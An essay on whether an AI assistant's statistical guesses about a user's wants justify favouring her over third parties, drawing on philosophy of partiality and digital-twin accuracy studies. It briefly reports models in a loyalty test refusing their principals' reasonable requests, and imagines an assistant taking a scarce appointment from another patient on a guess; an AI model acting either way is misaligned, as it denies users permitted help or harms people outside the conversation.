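# Whether Statistically Inferred Preferences Count as Knowledge That Justifies Favouring a User

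## What does it mean for an AI to favour a user because of what it has inferred about them?

Partiality means giving one person's interests more weight, or more effort, than the equal interests of others. Parents show it towards their children and friends towards their friends, and moral philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies it. One of the older justifications is that people know best what those close to them need, so they do more good by helping them than by helping strangers. An AI assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from vast amounts of text, also often acts for one person, its user, but much of what it has to go on about that person's wants is statistical guesswork. It is unclear whether such guesswork can justify partiality in the way a friend's knowledge is supposed to.

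Suppose a woman asks her assistant to find her a dermatologist for a rash. The only suitable clinic has one opening this week and no others for three weeks. She hasn't said how soon she wants the visit, but the assistant infers that she would hate to wait, based on the slightly worried tone of her message and what people who write such messages usually want. It books the opening. A notice on the clinic's booking page says that another patient with a similar complaint is hoping for an earlier date, and that patient now has to wait three weeks. The assistant never asked the woman whether she would mind waiting, so its inference may be wrong.

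The story needs only technology that people already use. The online scheduling company Zocdoc now lets AI agents search for doctors and book visits for patients, according to Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*. Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*, described the same service inside Meta's assistant, with more than 200,000 healthcare providers on offer. The Thursday opening comes from Zocdoc's chief executive, Kharraz (2026), who, in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?*, used a dermatologist's free slot at that hour to illustrate what an agent cannot confirm without a booking system. Such openings are scarce. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, cited a 2025 survey that put the average wait for a nonurgent physical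 with a family doctor in US cities at 23.5 days.

Zocdoc requires an agent to get the patient's consent before it books or cancels, as Hughes noted. But a patient who agrees to a Thursday appointment has not told anyone how much worse the later date would be for her, and the man on the waiting list has not agreed to anything.

### Tailoring and favouring

An inferred preference is a want or priority that a model attributes to a user who has not stated it. An assistant can use one to tailor its help or to favour the user. *Tailoring* means fitting help to what the user seems to want, at no one else's expense. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user once said that they like Thai food, and ChatGPT may take this into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. The user stated that they like Thai food, but ChatGPT would be inferring that they want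 it today. *Favouring* means putting the user's interests ahead of those of a third party, meaning anyone else affected by what the model does for the user. The dermatology booking is an example of favouring, which needs a justification that tailoring does not.

Personalisation and partiality are easy to conflate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study of how such systems should behave, grants that the concept of an assistant presumably allows "some degree of personalisation or partiality in favour of the user", which reads as if permission for one were permission for the other. The study is more careful elsewhere. It recognises that an assistant may win critical resources or opportunities for its user at someone else's expense, and it counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at the expense of society.

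The distinction matters because different people bear the consequences. A wrong lunch guess takes a few seconds of the user's time, and she can correct it on the spot. In the clinic case, the man loses out whether the guess is right or wrong, and he cannot correct it because he never sees it.

Invented numbers can show how far the two standards differ. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident in each guess, and a good lunch suggestion is worth 1 unit to the user while a bad one is worth −0.1. Suggesting Thai food is then worthwhile at any confidence above about 9%, so 70% is more than enough. Suppose also that the Thursday opening is worth 8 units to the man, and to the woman 10 if she minds waiting and 2 if she does not. Its expected worth to her is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is less than its worth to him. If both people count equally, the assistant does more good by leaving the opening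 alone unless its confidence is above 75%. If the opening were worth 9.5 to the man, the threshold would be about 94%. So a guess that is good enough for tailoring can be too uncertain for favouring, and the confidence that favouring requires depends on facts about another person, whom the assistant may know nothing about.

Someone might object that all this is irrelevant because an assistant's job is to take its user's side, and the objection has some merit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the legal duty of loyalty to AI. Under this duty, the benefits of an agent's actions go to the principal (the person for whom the agent acts). The paper concludes that developers should train AI agents to be loyal except where this would break the law. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested this kind of loyalty by having an agent deal with another party on its principal's behalf,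 and counted giving way under pressure as a failure. Of 13 leading models, nine failed their principals in no more than 19.5% of runs, while three failed in more than half because they refused so much, including their principals' own reasonable requests.

But in that test the principal briefs the agent. A woman selling a car states that she is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000, and the agent is loyal if it sticks to what she has stated. The dermatology patient has stated nothing about urgency, so an instruction to be loyal to her leaves open what she wants and how badly. Loyalty of this kind is also a separate defence of favouring a user. It would apply equally to an assistant that knew only her request, so it cannot show that inferring things about her adds any justification.

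### Where inferred preferences come from

The most obvious source of inferences about a user is the current conversation, including the words she chooses, what she asks first and what she leaves out. In the clinic case, the source is one sentence in which the user sounds worried.

Stored memory adds earlier conversations and other material to what the system can use. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The system selects what is relevant to each reply. Users can correct or delete what it has remembered, and a list of sources may appear below an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may be incomplete. Correction therefore works best on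 remembered facts that users can see, since an inference drawn from several of those facts may never appear as an item they can delete.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves memory as a set of topics while the user chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that by default it stores nothing on health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar matters, although users can choose to include these. Under that default, an assistant could not look up the woman's history of skin trouble in its memory, even if that history were the best available evidence of how much a delay would matter to her. It would have to rely more on other evidence.

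A first name, a spelling, or a mention of grandchildren or a particular newspaper can suggest a user's age, gender or politics, from which a model can infer what people of that sort tend to want. Rules about storage do not prevent this, because a cue can influence a response within a single conversation without entering memory. Such an inference may rest on a stereotype, a generalisation about a social group applied to a member of it.

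Finally there are the patterns that a model learned in training, and these come from other people. Developers commonly adjust a model using the judgements of paid raters who compare its answers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that the raters' preferences may then shape how the model treats people quite unlike them, and that pooling the ratings tends to favour the majority view among the raters. It would be a mistake to picture these patterns as one more ingredient alongside the others. A worried sentence is evidence of urgency only given some view about what people who write worried sentences usually want, and the model has that view from training. Even an inference from the user's own words passes through what other people are like. (The same is true, to some extent, of a friend's inferences.)

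### Partiality and its defences

*The ethics of partiality* (Lange, 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes partiality as the special concern people show for themselves and for those with whom they have a special personal relationship. Whether an AI model can have concern for anyone is a hard question, but a definition in terms of weight and effort avoids it because it requires only a pattern in how the assistant acts.

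Partiality is also relative to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) sets out the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, on which an agent is impartial towards a group in some respect if which members benefit or suffer makes no difference to the agent's actions in that respect. An assistant could be impartial among its users, working equally hard for each, and still be partial whenever it competes for an appointment with someone outside that group. A developer's promise to treat all users alike therefore doesn't address partiality against the man on the waiting list who is not a user.

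Defenders of partiality disagree about whether it matters in its own right. On relationship-based views, a friendship or family tie gives a person reasons that do not reduce to the general good. In Lange's example, someone may be permitted to give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, even though the result is worse overall. These reasons do not depend on knowledge of the other person, so a father who badly misreads his daughter still has reason to put her first. Lange lists as an open question whether relationships with AI could justify partiality in this way.

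Impartial defences of partiality count everyone's interests equally and justify partiality only where it does the most good overall. *The Special Obligations Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) points out that a utilitarian can think it useful for parents to give their own children priority while denying that those children matter more than anyone else's. The epistemic defence of partiality is an impartial defence on which favouring those we know best does the most good, because help guided by knowledge is more likely to succeed. Proponents of impartial arguments of this general kind include Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century and Frank Jackson and Robert Goodin in the twentieth.

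This is the natural defence to examine for AI, because an assistant may have no shared past with its user and no affection for her, but it does have information. However, if favouring her does more good because of what the assistant knows, then this defence fails where that knowledge is missing, and the third party's claim counts in full.

Favouring one's own user could also leave every user worse off if all assistants do it. Chappell and Meissner retell a case from Derek Parfit in which two parents can each either benefit their own child slightly or enable the other parent to benefit theirs more. Whatever the other does, each parent does better for their own child by choosing the slight benefit, but if both choose it, both children end up worse off than if neither had. The same could happen with booking assistants. If every assistant takes the earliest opening on a faint suspicion that its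 user dislikes waiting, early openings go to whoever's software checks first, and each user loses out on the day she really is in a hurry. A defence that appeals to the overall good therefore has to hold for the assistant's general policy as well as for a single booking.

### What the defence asks of an inference

"Knowing someone" covers several things that can vary independently. A clinic receptionist, for example, might judge from callers' voices how urgent their problems are. Her *reliability* is how often these judgements are right, say eight times in ten. Her *credence* is how confident she is in a particular judgement, from 0 to 1; she might be 0.95 sure that a caller is in pain. Her *calibration* is how closely her stated confidence matches the share of cases in which she is right, so if she always says 0.95 and is right eight times in ten, she is overconfident. A colleague who is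 right only six times in ten, and says 0.6, is less reliable but better calibrated, and may well do less harm because she can tell when she ought to ask.

*Acquaintance* is knowing a person through direct dealings with them rather than knowing facts about them. The caller's brother is acquainted with him, but an insurer with his complete medical file is not, although it may know more facts about him. A justification is *defeasible* if it holds for now but new evidence or stronger reasons could defeat it. The receptionist has a defeasible reason to put the caller first in the queue, which no longer holds when he mentions that next month would suit him better.

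The most generous of three answers is that inferred preferences justify favouring a user in the same way that a person's knowledge of a friend justifies favouring that friend. Friends also rely on hunches and on what people are generally like, and if a model's inferences are right as often as theirs, it is not obvious why the source should matter. For this answer to hold, models must be accurate about individuals, and probably calibrated as well.

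A sceptic answers that such inferences, however accurate, never justify favouring a user. The reason may be that a frequency among similar people is not knowledge of *this* person, or that favouring someone requires an acquaintance with them that the model lacks. The sceptic can still allow tailoring, where a wrong guess leaves nobody else worse off.

The remaining answer is that inferred preferences justify favouring a user only if the assistant does so cautiously. It should favour the user only modestly when a third party stands to lose a lot, and stop promptly if the user corrects the guess or someone else turns out to need the thing more. Such an assistant might hold the Thursday opening for a few minutes, ask the woman whether a date three weeks off would do, and release the opening if she said yes.

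## What must an agent know about someone for that knowledge to justify favouring them?

The epistemic defence of partiality grew out of a dispute about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, with everyone's happiness counting equally. Critics complained that utilitarians ignore the special claims of children, friends and benefactors. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought these critics had misunderstood the view. Jeremy Bentham's formula that every man counts for one, and nobody for more than one, is a rule for adding up happiness and does not require each person to spread their help evenly. If uneven help produces more happiness, a utilitarian has to recommend it.

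### Why help from people who know us tends to work

Sidgwick argued that people usually provide for their own happiness better than for anyone else's, partly because they know their own desires more intimately. He extended the argument to friends and relatives, writing that help that springs from affection is "less likely to be frustrated from defect of knowledge". He reasoned that affection gives a person a strong motive to study what would really make the loved one happy, and that the sympathy accompanying it makes this study more effective. A mother notices over the years what cheers her son up because she cares about him, and she probably also reads his moods better than a stranger who had watched him for just as long.

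On this account she has to know what would make him happy, which is not always what he wants. An assistant might correctly infer that the woman with the rash wants an appointment this week, even though the rash would clear up on its own in ten days. An inferred preference is therefore a less direct guide to someone's happiness than the knowledge Sidgwick had in mind. But friends also confuse what someone wants with what would benefit them, and the arithmetic below does not include this difference.

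Knowledge was only one of Sidgwick's reasons for partiality, and he gave others more space. He argued that affection is among the greatest pleasures, that people come to expect help from those close to them and are hurt when it does not arrive, and that society needs a settled arrangement for raising children. He thought each of these reasons could be outweighed. Most of them are hard to apply to an assistant, but the one about expectations might apply. A woman who has used the same assistant for a year may well expect it to take her side, and her disappointment would matter somewhat even if the assistant knew her badly.

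Frank Jackson (1991) put much more weight on knowledge in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. He was defending consequentialism, the broader family of views on which only an act's results determine whether it is right. On his version, people should go by *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probability. People can predict results better when their acts affect a small and familiar group, so they can live well by consequentialist standards while looking after a few others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality, Jackson holds that concentrating on particular people is more efficient than trying to benefit humanity at large, and that it will involve forming close relationships with them.

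An act can have the highest expected value even when the agent knows that it is not the best one available. Suppose a woman has a gift to give away. Her friend would gain 8 units from it. Among ten strangers, one would gain 20 and the other nine would gain 1 each, but she cannot tell which is which. A stranger picked at random would gain 2.9 on average, so she should give the gift to her friend, even though she knows that one of the strangers would gain more. If a neighbour then identifies that stranger, she should give it to the stranger instead. Her reason for favouring her friend therefore depended as much on her ignorance about the strangers as on her knowledge of the friend.

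Jackson's strategy also makes knowledge partly a result of partiality. Someone who concentrates on helping a few people gets to know them, which makes her later help more effective. This gives her a reason to keep helping the same people, but not a reason to have chosen them in the first place. An assistant that stores memories of its user is in much the same position, because each conversation makes that user somewhat easier to help than a newcomer.

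Whether concentrating on a few people is more efficient is an empirical question, and Brian Weatherson called Jackson's claim about it bold in *Consequentialisms* (2003). Aid to strangers is an obvious difficulty for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries can prevent deaths from hunger and preventable disease by giving away part of their income. A donor need not know any recipient by name to be confident that a starving child needs food. Intimate knowledge helps a lot in choosing a birthday present, because tastes vary, but it helps very little when the need is severe and nearly everyone shares it.

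Sidgwick thought that most people lack the power or knowledge to do much good to more than a very small number of others, and that their strongest benevolent impulses should be correspondingly limited. But his main reason why the rich should not simply give their spare wealth to the poor was that people are happier on the whole when adults expect to provide for themselves. Helping the victim of a sudden, unforeseeable calamity does little to weaken that expectation. So it was enough for him to learn one fact about a stranger, that such a calamity had left them unable to escape pain. His theoretical duty to consider that person's happiness as much as his own then became practical at once, and he had to help as far as he could without a greater loss to himself or others.

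### The advantage is comparative

Let *p* be the probability that help matches what a person wants, *b* the benefit if it does, and *c* the loss if it does not. The expected value of helping is then *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose that *b* is 10 and *c* is 5, and that an assistant would match its user's wants 75% of the time and a stranger's 65% of the time. Helping the user is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25, and helping the stranger is worth 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 5 = 4.75. If the assistant can help only one of them, it does more good by helping the user, until the stranger's possible gains and losses are both about 1.32 times hers (6.25 ÷ 4.75). The calculation gives her interests no extra weight, and she comes first only because the assistant is more likely to match her wants.

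The priority that a ten-point advantage in accuracy gives her depends heavily on the size of the loss when help goes wrong. In the table, only the loss changes, while the benefit stays at 10 and the two probabilities stay at 75% and 65%.

| Loss when help misses | Value of helping the user | Value of helping the stranger | How many times greater the stranger's stakes must be to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
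| 0 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 4.75 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3.00 |

So the defence is weakest where a bad guess costs nothing and strongest where misdirected help does real damage. (In the damaging cases it may also be better to help nobody until the agent has found out more, and the section on how much favouring an uncertain inference warrants takes this up.)

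If the assistant can infer both people's wants equally well, the user's advantage disappears. With 75% accuracy for each, both figures are 6.25, so even a slightly greater need would favour the stranger. Raising accuracy to 95% for both increases each figure to 9.25 but leaves them tied. If the assistant were right about the stranger 80% of the time and about the user 75% of the time, the figures would be 7 and 6.25, and the defence would support favouring the stranger. No level of accuracy about a user is enough by itself, because the defence requires the assistant to know more about her, in the respects that bear on helping, than it knows about whoever would lose.

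I think this poses a problem for AI that is easy to miss. A mother's knowledge of her son sets him apart because much of it is useless for anyone else's son. But much of what a language model brings to a user is general patterns in what people want, which also apply to any third party about whom it has a similar scrap of evidence. The model has knowledge that sets the user apart only where her own words and history have taught it more than those patterns would have supplied for anyone. The next section reports measurements of how much more it learns.

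In the dermatology case, the assistant may even know more about the man than about the woman. It guessed from a worried sentence that she would hate to wait, while the clinic's notice stated that he was hoping for an earlier date. The assistant therefore has better evidence that he wants the opening than that she does. It does not know how much a delay would harm either of them.

Someone could reply that the assistant need not have read the notice. If it had known nothing about the man, the user would have been the only person it could help with any confidence, and its advantage in knowing her would have looked very large. But if that reply worked, an assistant could strengthen its justification for favouring its user by not looking at anyone else, which can't be right. Looking is an act with an expected value, so when it takes a moment and might reveal that someone else needs the opening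 more, a consequentialist has to look before relying on ignorance. A parent with three jobs can honestly say they have no time to find out about other people's children, but software that can read a booking page in a second has a much weaker excuse.

### Who should be appointed, and where the duty comes from

Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, gave knowledge a different role in the argument. He asked whether states may put their own citizens first, and built his answer from smaller cases, including one in which a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach. Everyone present has a duty to save him, but if hundreds of people jump in, they will obstruct one another and several may drown instead of one. If the beach has an appointed lifeguard, the duty falls to the lifeguard in particular. Goodin calls this the *assigned responsibility* model, in which special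 duties are general duties that a community has assigned to particular agents, and have no moral force beyond that of the general duties.

Hospitals assign duties in the same way. Patients get better care when each has their own doctor than when every doctor divides her time equally among all the patients. One of Goodin's reasons is the "lumpiness" of information, together with people's limited capacity to process it about many cases at once. Knowledge of a patient tends to be useful only in large pieces, so a doctor who has read a tenth of the file cannot do a tenth of the job. Suppose ten doctors have ten patients and learning one patient's history takes an hour. The reading takes ten hours in total if each patient has one doctor, but a hundred if every doctor treats every patient. Goodin also mentions the gains from specialisation, and procedures such as adversarial trials, which presuppose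 that each person has an advocate.

This resembles the epistemic defence in that knowledge helps to explain why dividing up the work does more good. But Goodin separates whom to appoint from why the appointee has a duty. Some people would make better lifeguards than others, which is a reason to appoint them. Yet Goodin says the lifeguard's special responsibility derives "wholly from the fact that they were appointed". A stronger swimmer sunbathing nearby does not acquire this responsibility by being stronger. Likewise, a doctor who takes over a patient is responsible for him before she has opened his file.

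The lumpiness argument also depends on facts about human beings that may not hold for machines. If a model could absorb a hundred case histories as easily as one, saving reading time would no longer be a reason to give each person a separate assistant. Privacy might be another reason, because users would not want an assistant to draw on their medical history when it helps their neighbours, and a rule keeping the histories apart would produce the same lumpy pattern. But the assistant would then know its user better than it knows the neighbours because of the assignment, so that knowledge could not be the original justification for the assignment.

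### Does an appointment excuse poor knowledge?

Goodin's model partly justifies an assistant in favouring a user it knows poorly. She chose the assistant and the developer offered it for this purpose, so it is assigned to her roughly as a lifeguard is assigned to a beach. On this view, its duty to work for her does not depend on how good its guesses about her are. Nobody expects a lifeguard to prove before each rescue that no better swimmer is present, and an assistant that reconsidered its role with every uncertain inference would be useless.

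The rescue succeeds, however, because the appointment, rather than the inference, justifies favouring the woman. Like the duty of loyalty, the appointment would do so even if the assistant had inferred nothing about her.

Appointing an agent to act for someone also leaves open much of what the agent must do. Goodin remarks that an assignment has to specify this as well as who the agent is, and that even familiar duties, such as a parent's duty to provide a healthful diet, are vague about what they require. An assistant told to find a dermatologist, for example, has not been told whether to take the only opening when someone else is waiting for it. It will probably decide by guessing how much its user would mind a delay. The quality of the guess therefore matters again, because it determines whether appointing the assistant does the good it was meant to do.

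A further condition concerns the third party. Goodin thinks that states may press their own citizens' claims because everyone is supposed to have a state to press theirs. When a person has no such protector, as refugees do not, he thinks it is wrong for a state to press its citizens' claims strongly to that person's disadvantage. Similarly, he thinks lawyers may fight as hard as they can for their clients only if everybody has legal representation. On this reasoning, the woman's assistant may push for the opening if the man has his own assistant or a receptionist is looking after the waiting list. If he is relying on a notice that nobody else will act on, the assistant should hold back. How well it knows the woman makes no difference to this condition. Goodin concluded that in the actual world, giving priority to compatriots is often wrong, and perhaps ordinarily so.

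Goodin held that bystanders should normally stay out of the water and let the lifeguard work, but he excepted cases of "clear and gross incompetence". The formula suggests a threshold for when an assistant would fall under this exception. The expected value of its help drops to zero when *p* equals *c*/(*b* + *c*), which is one third with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 5. An assistant that matched its user's wants less often than that would do her more harm than good. One that was right half the time would be mediocre, but its help would still be worth 2.5 on average. Goodin's rule would presumably leave it in place, at least until whoever appointed it found a better one.

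That floor is too low to justify favouring someone. The lifeguard takes nothing from anyone else by saving the swimmer, whereas the assistant that books the opening takes it from the man. If the assistant could instead help a stranger at a value of 4.75, favouring its user does more good only if it is right about her more than 65% of the time, not just a third of the time. The exception for gross incompetence protects the person in the appointee's care, but a third party can lose out even when the assistant is perfectly competent, or when it is only moderately incompetent, which would never justify replacing it.

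The incompetence also has to be clear to somebody. People on a beach can see a lifeguard floundering. But when an assistant overestimates how much a user minds waiting, she gets an early appointment and has no reason to complain, and the man does not learn why his date never moved. Goodin assigns the question of whether to replace an appointee to "another level" and "another forum", which for assistants would mean developers, regulators and the users who choose between products. They would have to look for such errors deliberately, because individual bookings will not reveal them. They also have more reason to look than a town council with one weak lifeguard, since one model may make the same misjudgement for many users.

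Goodin holds that when the person with primary responsibility cannot or will not carry it out, the duty passes to others, who have what he calls *back-up responsibilities*. He worried that appointing one person excuses everyone else too easily, so that onlookers stand idle while the lifeguard botches a rescue. If a clerical error leaves a patient without a doctor, all the hospital's doctors are jointly responsible for that patient. *The Special Obligations Objection* similarly concludes that once other people know about children who have no parents or whose parents abuse them, those children's full moral standing compels a remedy.

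If the assistant cannot tell what its user needs, the obvious back-up is the user, who on Sidgwick's view knows best anyway. If it comes across someone whom nobody is looking after, it shares responsibility for that person, which its appointment did not cancel. This responsibility has limits. Goodin considers well-off Swedes who know that the welfare state would feed their children if they did not, and who might therefore seem obliged to send all their own food to people who are starving. He avoids that result by saying that an important part of a back-up duty is to get the community to act, rather than trying to do everything oneself. An assistant could similarly tell the clinic that two patients want the same opening, without having to take charge of the waiting list.

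### When the facts about who knows what change

Many philosophers object to any defence of partiality that depends on facts of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates the difficulty with a choice between giving *x* units of good to a friend and *x* + 1 units to a stranger. A consequentialist has to choose the stranger unless doing so would cause long-run damage to the friendship, the agent's character or friendship as an institution. If a person's knowledge enabled her to do more good by ignoring her friends altogether, she would have to ignore them. Most people believe that friendship matters in itself, and would find it odd if a friend's claim on them shrank whenever they got to know somebody else.

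*Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, by the philosopher Michael Smith, describes a case in which knowledge cannot justify favouring someone. Bloggs has $100 to give to either his child or a stranger. He believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more from what he would buy, and that the consequences are otherwise identical. Bloggs gives the money to his child. He cannot justify this by saying that he knows better what the child would gain, because he has a view about both recipients and believes the stranger would gain more. Anyone who thinks that he acted permissibly must have some other justification in mind.

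An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, helps to explain why knowledge about someone cannot justify favouring them. A woman in a bar knows that someone has poisoned her neighbour's drink, and she knows of no other poisoned drink. She ought to warn him simply because he is a person, and anyone else who knew about the poison would have the same duty. Her knowledge puts her in a position to carry out a duty she owes to everybody, but it does not create a special tie to him. Similarly, an assistant's information about its user gives it an opportunity to do her some good, but does not make her interests more important than those of someone else about whom it could learn the same things.

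Consequentialists can accept most of this and deny that it is a problem. They point out that the simple choice between *x* and *x* + 1 rarely occurs, because neglecting a friend usually hurts more than neglecting a stranger and damages the trust on which later help depends. They can also defend partiality as a habit. According to *Consequentialism and Partiality* (2020), Mill and Sidgwick held that following rules of thumb that favour partial behaviour is a good strategy for producing value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Peter Railton went further, arguing that a good consequentialist has reason to cultivate the dispositions that close relationships require, even though these will occasionally lead to acts with slightly worse results.

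This reply implies that some acts of love are wrong, and *The Special Obligations Objection* accepts that implication. It says that a parent who saves their own child instead of five others does the wrong thing, but from a motive that society has good reason to encourage. It borrows Parfit's term for this, "blameless wrongdoing". Critics find it hard to believe that being a good friend involves regularly acting wrongly, even if blamelessly.

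Weatherson describes a way to keep partiality without relying on Jackson's claim about efficiency. On this theory, one world is better than another if people would prefer to live in it without knowing who they would be. He thinks he would prefer a world in which parents pay special attention to their own children to one in which everyone simply maximises happiness. Jamie Dreier then raised a problem for the theory by asking about a hundred parents on a beach and a hundred children who need rescuing. If each parent goes for their own child, 98 children survive, but if they all go for the children in most danger, 99 do. People who did not know whether they would be the extra child who drowns would presumably want the parents to save 99, and Weatherson suggested that the ideal might be parents who are disposed to put their own children first but act against that disposition here. Those parents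 need to know which children are in most danger, and a father's long acquaintance with his daughter's tastes and moods does not help him judge that.

The objection seems to me much weaker against an assistant than against a friend. People are confident that a friendship should survive the discovery that a stranger would gain slightly more, so a theory that denies this needs a defence. Few people are as sure about booking software. If an assistant is justified in favouring its user only because this does more good, it isn't a problem that the justification lapses when the assistant learns that someone else needs the opening more.

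Railton's reply, however, does not apply well to an assistant. People need fairly fixed dispositions because someone who kept recalculating whether to stand by a friend could hardly be a friend. Smith interprets the whole objection along these lines, as the worry that if enough people tried to maximise impartial value, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. An assistant that leaves the Thursday opening to the man may disappoint its user, but it gives up nothing of that sort unless it has projects and attachments of its own. The better argument for giving it a steady disposition is that a user who cannot predict when her assistant will act for her may stop relying on it. Clear rules about when it gives way would meet that concern, and she would need them just as much from an assistant that knew her well.

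## How accurate are models' inferences about one person, and do the models know when they are wrong?

Researchers build *digital twins* of real people to find out how much a model can learn about one person. They give a language model a long record of someone's answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Then they ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

### What 500 answers add

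*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this kind. The team ran 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people, publishing in advance what they would measure. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Each digital twin combined GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with one participant's answers to more than 500 questions about background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Participants spent almost two and a half hours answering these questions, and few users have probably told an assistant as much about themselves in such an organised form.

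Peng and colleagues scored each twin's answer as 1 minus its distance from the person's answer, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.833. To measure how much the full record helped, they also tested the same model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information. The table adds the average error that each score implies on a 1–7 scale, which for the full record is (1 − 0.748) × 6 = 1.51 points.

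| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Average miss on a 1–7 scale | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 1.51 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.60 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 2.23 | 0.001 |

With 500 of a person's answers, the model came less than a tenth of a point closer to that person than it did with no information about them. The improvement over giving it 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. This raises a suspicion about stereotypes, which is discussed in the next section.

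An accuracy of 0.748 also sounds better than it is. If equal numbers of people gave each answer from 1 to 7, a program that always answered 4 would miss by 1.71 points on average and score 0.714 without any information about the people.

### Why correlation across people matters more

A model can score well on accuracy because it has learned what most people would answer, and this is no help in telling one person from another. The correlations in the table are a better guide here. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in step with the people's, and 0 that they contained no information about who scored higher. (The model with no personal information got slightly above 0 only because some participants saw different versions of a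 question.)

Researchers can also calculate a correlation across questions for one person, which measures whether the twin gives high answers where that person does. This correlation is usually much higher, but it can be very misleading. If a hundred users rated ten things, from prompt refunds to spam calls, nearly all of them would like refunds and hate spam. A model that produced the same ten ratings for every user would therefore match each user's pattern almost perfectly, but its ratings would not show which of two users hates spam more.

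Favouring one person over another depends on that sort of comparison. People generally prefer an early appointment to a late one, so the question in the clinic case is whether the woman would mind waiting more than the man would. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that the answers of two randomly chosen people's twins would put those people in the right order about 56% of the time. Using demographic facts alone would get the order right about 55% of the time, and a coin toss 50%.

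The two correlations also differ in practice. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several newer models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma 4, on 17 tasks from an earlier digital-twin study. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. The same twins reached medium to high correlations across questions.

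Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove any information about individuals. They reanalysed 12 experiments with twins built on GPT-4.1-mini. One tested whether people choose differently when a choice is described in terms of losses rather than gains. The twins' average effect was close to the human one (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but among people who had read the same description, the correlation between twins' and humans' answers was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Many of these experiments test quirks of reasoning that have no obvious link to anything in a person's record, so they probably understate what a model could infer about a person's wants. They still show that a model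 can estimate a group's average response fairly closely while predicting almost nothing about how its members differ.

The full record improved correlation more than accuracy, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full records put the two people in the right order. On that outcome, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but barely changed accuracy. An assistant that had to choose between the two people would do much better with the full records, but it couldn't rely on this advantage in general because the average over 164 outcomes was much lower.

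Peng and colleagues found little sign that a better model would get more out of the same record. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. They also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, on other participants' real answers to each question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, even with 650 people's answers. This suggests that two and a half hours of questionnaires contain only modest information about how someone will answer an unrelated question, though a program with more training data might find more.

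The twins' errors mostly made people seem more typical than they were. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. Zhang and Ma also found that twins answered too high for people at the low end of a scale and too low for people at the high end. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that a few facts from a person's profile predicted the twin's answers better than they predicted the person's. A model is therefore most likely to misjudge a user with unusual preferences. Real knowledge would also be worth most for that user, because anyone can guess what a typical user wants.

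### More favourable results

Other studies have found much higher accuracy. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the original result, widely known as "85% accuracy", is a relative figure. People do not always repeat their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which people agreed with themselves. A model given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale.

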